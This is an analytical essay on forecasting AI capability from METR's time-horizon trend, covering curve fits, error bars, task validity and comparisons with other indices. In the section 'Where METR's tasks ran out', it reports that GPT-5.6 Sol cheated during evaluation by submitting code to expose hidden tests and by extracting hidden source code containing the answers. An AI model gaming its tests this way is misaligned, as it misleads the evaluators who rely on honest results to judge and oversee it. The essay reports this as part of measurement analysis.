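METR finds its doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each horizon against the AI's release date and fitting a straight line. The points don't lie exactly on a line, so the doubling time depends on the starting date. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon doubled about four times, or roughly once every 180 days. In the following year, up to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about three and a half times, or roughly once every 100 days. A line that starts in 2019 averages this fast recent period with several slower years.

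Forecasters can interpret this in three ways. Perhaps progress varies around a stable long-run rate and has been unusually fast for a couple of years, in which case a doubling time of 196 days is the best guess. Perhaps it switched to a faster rate when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and the earlier years are irrelevant. Or perhaps the doubling time is shrinking steadily, and even 89 days is too long for the years ahead. Users of Lindy's law face a similar choice, because they must also decide when the trend began.

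The most recent rate also has the least evidence behind it. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but no interval for the one since 2024. The horizons of the models at the start of a line from 2024 are also hard to measure precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. In that range, a small gain in ability or a small error in measuring it therefore changes the horizon a lot. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, falls in the middle of the range. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old and 6.0 with the new. A line from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives a doubling time of about 113 days with the old software and 102 with the new.

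Nguyen and Fithian's result also makes the recent speed-up look more impressive. They point out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Most of the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the easier kind, while those in the following year were harder and still came faster.

Changing the tasks also changes the slope. When METR replaced its 170-task set with the 228-task one in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone therefore changed the doubling time by roughly a month.

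METR's first extrapolation used the long-run rate, which proved much too slow for the first year. In March 2025, METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and getting from an hour to a month takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months per doubling. The same rate implies a horizon of 3.3 hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month, which the seven-month rate would not have reached until March 2027. The prediction of a month-long horizon by 2030 may well come true, since even the seven-month rate would get there in the middle of 2029.

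Another extrapolation fell behind even sooner. Researchers who measure how well AI does without writing out its reasoning first, a harder test with much shorter horizons, fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put the September model's horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They had seven years of data, and the forecast for 2028 lasted about five months. (Astra solved nearly all their tasks, so the new estimate is rough, but even its lower end is above 7 minutes.)

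### How solid is the latest point?

Any error in the latest model's score carries over into a forecast that starts from it. In March 2026 METR tested how much its time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on its methods. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out tasks whose contents are public, mostly because those tasks included a few long machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

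Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%. In one check, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. The model's rare failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which lengthened the estimate.

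The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

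Most of METR's alternatives therefore point to a lower current horizon. A 40% cut would delay the month-long horizon by only about two months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or five months if it doubles every 196 days, because the cut is equivalent to about three quarters of a doubling.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the calculation, including attempts in which the person failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the line on a logarithmic chart but does not change its slope,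 which determines the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the fitted line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster and make the tasks look shorter than they are. Setting that possibility aside, a 10% change in a 131-day doubling time changes a three-year projection by less than a factor of two, while starting the line in 2024 rather than 2019 changes the projection by a factor of about 110. Better timing of METR's human testers would help, but forecasters would still have to choose which years to use.

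### What other technologies suggest

Seven years of AI data cannot show how often such trends break. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied this question for technology in general. They collected cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For various past dates, they took only the previous six years of costs and extended the trend by up to twenty years. They then compared the resulting forecasts, more than 6,000 in all, with the actual costs.

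They treated each technology as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. If a model scores far above METR's straight line, the line implies that later models will fall back towards it. In a random walk, by contrast, each shock is permanent, and the forecast continues from the latest point. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

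A forecast of this kind goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year and pile up, which adds τ to the error variance over τ years. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* yearly changes, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which adds τ²/*m*. The forecaster must estimate *K* from the same short record too, which multiplies the total by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², is

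(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The METR series covers seven yearly steps from 2019 to 2026, so *m* = 7 and the multiplier is 6/4, or 1.5. To turn the formula into a forecast error, we can assume that yearly growth varies around its average by one doubling. This is reasonable because the horizon doubled about twice a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and about three and a half times in the following year.

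| Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/7 | After multiplying by 1.5 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.71 | 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 3.86 | 2.0 doublings, or a factor of 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 6.43 | 2.5 doublings, or a factor of 5.8 |

The typical error is the square root of the value in the column before it. At 131 days per doubling, an error of 2.5 doublings makes a three-year forecast wrong by about eleven months.

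The squared errors in Farmer and Lafond's data were about twice what this simple version predicts, because it assumes that each year's shock is independent, while good and bad years tended to come in runs. With the amount of carry-over from one year to the next that best matched their data, the typical three-year error in the AI example rises to about 3.2 doublings, or a factor of nine. Their formula is only approximate for records this short.

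They also found that the fastest-improving technologies improved least steadily. In their data, *K* was roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. At the 131-day rate, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, so the same relationship would make *K* about two doublings instead of one and would double every error in the table. But the fastest-improving technology in their sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved only about 1.2 times a year. Using the relationship to judge how far the AI trend can be extended would therefore mean extending the relationship itself well beyond the data.

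On balance, the study supports forecasters who expect trends to continue. Trends in some of the 53 technologies did break, but these breaks, which are included in the measured errors, were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of forecasts up to eleven years ahead. But they had selected technologies that improved over the whole record, leaving out 13 that did not, such as nuclear electricity, and a forecaster looking at a young technology does not know which group it will end up in.

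Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more past years, up to sixteen, as one would expect if each technology's rate were stable. This favours starting the line in 2019. A line that starts in 2024 has only about two yearly steps, and the formula requires more than three. Two years of steady progress could reflect a lasting new rate or chance, and telling which usually requires waiting for more data.

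Extrapolating from how much people have built or spent, rather than from the calendar, helps less than one might hope, though many forecasters prefer it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches by testing Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to how much of it people have made so far. In most cases, forecasts based on production missed in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount. An AI forecast based on dates and one based on investment could therefore easily agree and both be wrong.

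### Straight lines, bends and ceilings

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant underlying rate. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a curve instead of a straight line, the errors can be much larger, and curvature is hard to detect in a short record.

Here is an invented example. For three years an AI's horizon has grown by about 2.8 doublings a year, and a forecaster is choosing between a straight line and two slightly bent versions of it. With *t* as the number of years from today, and *a* as the height of the straight line today, the three are

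log₂ *H* = *a* + 2.8*t* + *c*[(*t* + 1.5)² − 0.75]

with *c* equal to 0, 0.3 or −0.3. Over the past three years, the bent curves never differ from the straight line by more than 0.45 doublings, or a factor of 1.4. METR's error bars are often a factor of two in each direction, so the measurements would fit all three about equally well. One year from now, each bent curve differs from the line by a factor of 3. After three years it differs by a factor of almost 60. The upward curve is racing ahead by then, while the downward curve has almost stopped growing.

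Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in METR's real results. METR calculates each AI's horizon separately and then fits a line to the horizons. Moss instead fitted everything together, using a model from educational testing that gives each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty. Moss tried four ways that ability could grow over time, and all four fitted the data about equally well.

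| Growth of the time horizon | Reaches one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law (slightly faster than exponential) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating (S-shaped) | almost never | none |

Each interval holds only if its curve is the right one. A forecaster who reports only the exponential row seems to know the date to within about fourteen months, but the quadratic curve's central date falls outside that range, and the saturating curve gives no date. The dates also move further apart as the curves are extended. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, the exponential and quadratic dates are 31 months apart instead of 10.

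Moss's exponential date is later than the ones at the start of this section, although Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months is the same as METR's 131 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's about five hours to 167 hours by the autumn of 2027. Moss may be counting all of the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month, which would account for most of the difference. This does not affect the comparison between shapes, but dates for a "one month" horizon are comparable only if the sources define a month the same way.

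A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. The researcher guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would do best. Moss then added the earlier models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. All of them fitted poorly around the middle of 2024, when growth abruptly became steeper. Moss suggested that two straight lines joined near OpenAI's first reasoning model might look better than any smooth curve, but did not test this.

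On a chart, a kink, where growth changes speed once, can look like continuous acceleration. After a kink, though, the doubling time should stay near its new value, while under continuous acceleration it should keep falling. The 3.6 months that Faisal reports for November is no shorter than the 89 days METR found in January, which fits a kink better. But the tasks have changed, and METR found a clear speed-up after October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, so the question is still open.

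Long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 131 days. The first 3.4 doublings take 13 months instead of the 15 they would take at a constant rate, a difference too small to detect given METR's error bars. But the total time for infinitely many doublings is only 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in about three years and seven months. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which is a reason to expect the doubling time to shrink eventually. The AI Futures Project's timelines model includes a parameter for how quickly it shrinks, and changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050. Moss tried fitting a curve that becomes infinite at a definite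 date and found that the data did almost nothing to narrow down that date.

Ceilings are just as hard to see in advance. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to the trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of such a curve is so close to an exponential that tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage by which the horizon falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% below at a tenth of the ceiling and a full doubling behind only at half.

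METR is right that a logistic curve would be a poor basis for a forecast. But if today's time horizon is 40 hours, METR's data would look much the same even if growth were going to stop at 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

### A ceiling that did not hold

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) estimates a ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the 15 models that had set records on METR's older task set, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Alexander used this Wharton team's sigmoid as an example of a premature forecast. The curve's inflection point, where the time horizon in minutes grows fastest, is 6 June 2025. By this estimate, progress had already begun to slow eight months before the paper appeared.

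Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by a fifth adds about 1,200 to the total squared error, while predicting double the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would count about fourteen times as much as the other. When the fit is in minutes, a few recent models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and their scores in minutes rose in a nearly straight line over a single year. The middle of a sigmoid looks like that, but so do short pieces of many other curves. Since METR's errors grow in proportion to the horizon, logarithms are the more natural choice.

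The sigmoid fits much better than METR's exponential by Ge and colleagues' measure, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they chose the sigmoid to minimise that error, and METR did not fit its exponential that way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

Their more interesting proposal splits an AI's ability into two parts. One is the base model, which improves with more data and greater size, and the other is the reasoning that developers have trained into models since late 2024. The parts multiply:

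horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning part is zero for models that do not use reasoning. In the version Ge and colleagues prefer, the base part passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning part was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. They also prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, then levels off. A smooth exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, each arriving as the gains from the previous one run out, and it would end if the breakthroughs stopped.

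The evidence that the two parts grow as sigmoids is weak. They also tried exponential growth for both parts and got a mean squared error of 2,875, far worse than the 340 for METR's plain exponential. But METR's exponential is a special case of that model, with the reasoning term set to zero, so the larger model should have done at least as well if they had fitted it to the same target, rather than to success rates on individual tasks. The error figures therefore partly reflect the different fitting methods and cannot show that growth in the two parts is sigmoid.

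Later models provided a fairer test of the simple sigmoid, which had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's older tasks, the last model to set a record before that date was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and the next was xAI's Grok 4, with 109 minutes. The sigmoid's ceiling was therefore about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on those same older tasks. METR published that figure in 2025, before the Wharton paper came out, but the model was not among the 15. The score alone is weak evidence against the ceiling, which lies well inside its confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 720 minutes in February 2026. It was tested on the newer tasks, which tend to give recent models higher scores, but the change of tasks can't plausibly reconcile that score with the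 ceiling. The largest increase METR reported for a recent model was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 310 minutes, which is less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's score and well below even the bottom of Claude Mythos Preview's interval, 510 minutes.

The two-part model allowed for longer horizons. Its projections stayed close to METR's until July 2026, when METR's older trend implied a horizon of about six hours, and then flattened. The reasoning part had just passed its inflection point by then and could at most double, so if the base part had little left to add, the ceiling was about twelve or thirteen hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February, and a horizon of a working week in the autumn is about three times as high. By this rough estimate, the two-part curve with its published inflection dates has also failed.

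These failures refute the claim that METR's data up to late 2025 showed growth already slowing towards a ceiling of a few hours. They do not show that growth is exponential or has no ceiling, since a curve with a ceiling of 400 hours would have passed the same test, and so would Moss's quadratic. Nor do they refute the idea of staggered breakthroughs, because anyone can add a third sigmoid for whatever has driven progress since. But if every overshoot counts as a new breakthrough, the theory fits any record and predicts nothing until someone says in advance which breakthrough is running out and when.

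Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to highlight how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and that continued exponential improvement was plausible. They did not claim that their own forecast was reliable. Their curve supports the point about fragility, since a reasonable-looking formula fitted to a small set of models produced a precise date that was wrong within weeks. Yet when they turned the work into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they called it *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title states as fact what the abstract still treats as a competing hypothesis. The data justify neither that confidence nor extending an exponential to 2029.

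Their paper leaves it to people who know the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is on its way. People who accept every point on METR's chart can still disagree about this. Someone who expects such an advance soon has grounds for extending the fast trend, while someone who expects none should plan for a plateau.

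## Whether the measured trend tracks the abilities that matter

If METR's trend line stayed straight until 2029, that would confirm a forecast about tasks like METR's. A forecast about jobs or the pace of research also depends on how well those tasks represent other work. Psychologists have the same concern about the construct validity of intelligence tests, meaning whether the tests measure what people take them to measure.

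### What Kwa would not conclude from the chart

In his January 2026 article for METR, Kwa also listed the limits of the time horizon as a measure. He thinks many people overstate the precision of its figures. The error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

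The kind of work affects the measured time horizon much more than these errors do. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at processing visual information. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

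METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields, so a forecaster could treat the gap between software and screen work as a delay. The gap is a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Screen work would reach today's software horizon in about two years if its horizon doubles every 131 days, and in around three if it doubles every 196 days. A forecast that is right about programming could therefore be years too early for ordinary office work.

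In some fields, the length of a task hardly predicts whether AI can do it, so a time horizon means little there. OpenAI found that the prices of jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming tasks, did not correlate with how often a model succeeded, though price should roughly follow the hours involved. Kwa does not know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite two similar results. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

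METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. By METR's own account, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a program scores every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a mistake. METR also found that AI performs worse on messier tasks, and that its success drops substantially when the scoring covers the work as a whole. Still, Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, since an AI that could not do tidy tasks would be unlikely to manage messy ones.

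Training could widen this gap. Kwa points out that a company can train a model on anything a program can grade. METR's results will overstate how well AI does in real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard to achieve. If companies train on more of these exercises, the overstatement could grow, and METR's trend would then be steeper than the trend in ordinary work.

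### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus considers unreliability the key problem with generative AI, and he objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address it. Kwa agrees that a horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand work of that length to AI. Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging or hard to notice.

Suppose a job takes a person four hours, an AI succeeds at it half the time, and checking the result takes one hour. The person spends an hour checking and half the time must then do the job, for an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours. An AI with a four-hour horizon therefore saves a quarter of the person's time, and it would save nothing if checking took two hours. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double how much people can automate, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably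 need it for more complicated problems.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which partly address Marcus's objection. GPT-4's was 37 seconds, and Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours, according to Naam. That is 8.6 doublings, compared with 7.9 for the 50% horizon if Mythos's was 16 hours. Requiring more reliability therefore shortens the horizons but doesn't slow their growth. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would take about nine months to grow from four hours to sixteen. Marcus himself says the 80% chart has the same general shape, so his objection is stronger against claims about what AI can do now than against claims about how fast it is improving.

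However, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement, and Kwa warns that better results on very hard tasks can lower it. The curve is even less trustworthy at higher success rates. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, the odds of success double whenever the task length halves. Success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon would be 16/99 of an hour, or about ten minutes. To measure it properly, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but Marcus is right that nobody has the data.

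People fail too, so 99% may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares each AI with METR's human testers. If both have success curves of the kind METR fits, with level α and slope β, the curves cross where

log₂ *t* = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

The horizon *t* is the task length below which an AI is more reliable than the human testers and above which it is less reliable. For GPT-5, *t* was 4.5 hours, while its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours. *t* doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. *t* becomes infinite once an AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than a person's does. One fitted curve reaches that point in September 2026, or in April 2027 if people can do 80% of 16-hour tasks.

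The measured testers did far worse than that. Their curve gives 22% success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones. METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and Kwa says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. An AI that outperformed them at every length might still be unfit to take over a month's work. But the comparison shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on how the horizon is defined, since METR's data give a doubling time of 1.9 months under one definition and 6.8 months under another.

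### Minutes, difficulty and ability

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They give each AI an ability score α and each task a difficulty θ, and assume

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − βθ

where *p* is the chance of success. They then fit a flexible curve that relates difficulty to human time, while allowing individual tasks to be easier or harder than their length suggests. If the curve turned out straight on a logarithmic time scale, METR's assumption would be right.

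The curve relating ability to time horizon is nearly straight except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so multiplying the horizon by a given factor does not always bring the same gain in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fit, their method did better than the straight-line version on every score they tried, mainly because it made better predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

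They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. They found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's points on its logarithmic axis almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on this set of tasks, even where its figures in minutes are misleading. This supports the claim that AI has been improving steadily on these tasks, but gives less support to forecasts that depend on AI reaching a horizon of a particular number of hours by a particular date.

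Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time is a meaningful measure. They also warn that tasks longer than METR's, which took up to about 30 hours, may not follow the same curve. If week-long and month-long tasks were almost equally difficult, a small improvement in AI could extend the horizon from a week to a month, whereas a steep rise in difficulty could stall the horizon even as AI kept improving.

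### No natural unit of capability

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the chart's critics, argues that AI capability has no natural scale. A footballer's running speed has proper units, but a player who runs twice as fast is not twice as good at football. Benchmark scores and time horizons can likewise show that one AI is better than another, but not how much better.

Lewis noticed that each additional 6% of METR's tasks that an AI completes goes with roughly one doubling of its time horizon. Four successive AIs might therefore have these results:

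| AI | Share of tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 2 hours |
| Second | 62% | 4 hours |
| Third | 68% | 8 hours |
| Fourth | 74% | 16 hours |

A chart of the middle column shows steady progress, while a chart of the last column, on a linear axis, shows rapidly accelerating growth. Real models show the same contrast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. That upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it raised the share of tasks completed by about eight percentage points.

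Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a mathematics PhD student could answer quickly, but he doubts that the student is many orders of magnitude better at mathematics. If he is right, an AI that improved by equal steps would still have an exponentially growing time horizon.

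The shape of a trend depends on the scale of its axis, so exponential growth in AI's time horizon is not enough to show that AI will soon be overwhelmingly capable, nor is linear growth in some other score enough to show that nothing dramatic can happen. Changing the scale doesn't affect a forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks by 2028, because the date on which AI reaches that point stays the same. But the forecaster still has to explain why completing such tasks matters.

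### Where METR's tasks ran out

Testing a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks requires very long tasks, and the set METR used until the autumn had only five that take humans 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times given for humans are more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones. She finds it very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

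Cheating can badly affect a measurement, as the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
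|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The middle interval extends to almost six working years because excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

Someone who wants to delegate work should count cheating as failure, because the work has not been done, but someone worried about AI breaking into computers should not, because finding the exploits took skill. Under either scoring, METR would still not know whether the model could have done the tasks honestly, which it needed to know to place the model on the chart.

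METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but a result that METR interprets using the trend cannot also be evidence that the trend has continued.

In November METR added longer tasks, which ease the shortage, and the open-ended ones also test judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. To take over AI research, an AI would need to choose such directions well, so a forecast of full automation depends on the abilities that METR's main trend measures least well.

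### Comparing METR's chart with a broader index

Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch assumes that an AI's score on a benchmark depends on its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* represents how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all these numbers together and compare models that have no benchmark in common. The scores have no everyday meaning. GPT-5 scores 150, but it scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

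The two measures largely agree. According to Naam, about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index covers many more tests and does not use human completion times, so the agreement is good evidence that METR's trend is not a quirk of its tasks or testers. The index can also help forecasters judge a surprising result. Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm when it appeared on METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was not far off the trend on Epoch's index.

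Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of this because, as Lewis suggests, both could be distorted in the same way. METR's shortest tasks involve a single action, while longer ones require many actions in a row. If an AI's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten steps right rises from 35% to 60%. An AI that improved at a constant rate could therefore seem to speed up as it moved from METR's short tasks to its long ones. Epoch's index gained many new reasoning benchmarks at about the same time, and these separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones.

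Epoch looked for the acceleration in three other sets of results. It found it in a group of mathematics tests and in a version of the time horizon, but not in a benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis thinks this fits his explanation but is far from conclusive. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores can't settle the question, because they are calculated on the assumption that all tasks separate AIs equally sharply.

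Both measures would also miss a weakness in judgement if it hardly affected scores on tests with clear answers. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's version of the index when it found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

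### What agents do at work

Records of AI agents doing real work offer a more direct test. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizons he derives from the companies' scores on Epoch's index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

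Part of this gap is because METR's testers were new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long.

Naam also argues that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives reason to doubt this. It reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

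| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. Doubling a task's length halved the odds in March and cut them by a little over a third in October. Depending on which of these figures we use, the improvement is equivalent to 1.5 to 2.8 doublings of task length in seven months, or one every 2.5 to 4.6 months, which is about as fast as METR's trend or faster.

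Naam's figures are for 80% success, which may explain the disagreement. A curve through OpenAI's two October results gives 50% success on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes, and the second figure is in line with his estimate. The 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, whereas for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks it is a quarter. Agents at OpenAI seem to fail more often for reasons that have little to do with task length, so shortening the tasks helps less. This is a rough calculation from four of the company's own estimates, but it suggests that agents' performance on real work lags their performance on METR's tests mostly in reliability.

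Success rates also vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. A forecast that AI will take over all of this work within two years can be right only if the 25% rises quickly, and the time horizon could keep doubling even if it doesn't.

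## Whether the causes of progress will fade, hold or strengthen

Whether OpenAI's agents keep getting better at writing code for its systems depends on what has been improving them, which a trend line doesn't show. Bathwater rising at two centimetres a minute makes the same straight line whether the rim is ten centimetres away or a hundred, but someone who can see the tap and the rim can tell when the rise will end.

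Some causes of progress can be easier to forecast than the trend itself. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, so a forecaster can already count much of the computing power that will exist in 2028, but not the research ideas that will exist by then. Knowing what drives AI progress should therefore make a forecaster more confident about some parts of the next three years than about others.

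### How fast the inputs are growing

Developers improve their models mainly by training them with more computation and by finding algorithms that make models more capable with the same computation. More computation requires money, chips and electricity. Most of the growth rates below are Epoch AI's estimates. The spending figure is the *Financial Times*'s total of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend, as of their first-quarter results. The revenue figure for Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, comes from the company itself.

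| Input | Growth | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training leading models | 4 to 5 times a year | 2024 |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 77% a year | 2026 |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | 106% a year | July 2026 |
| Power needed for the largest training runs | about 2 times a year | 2024 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times a year | 2024 |

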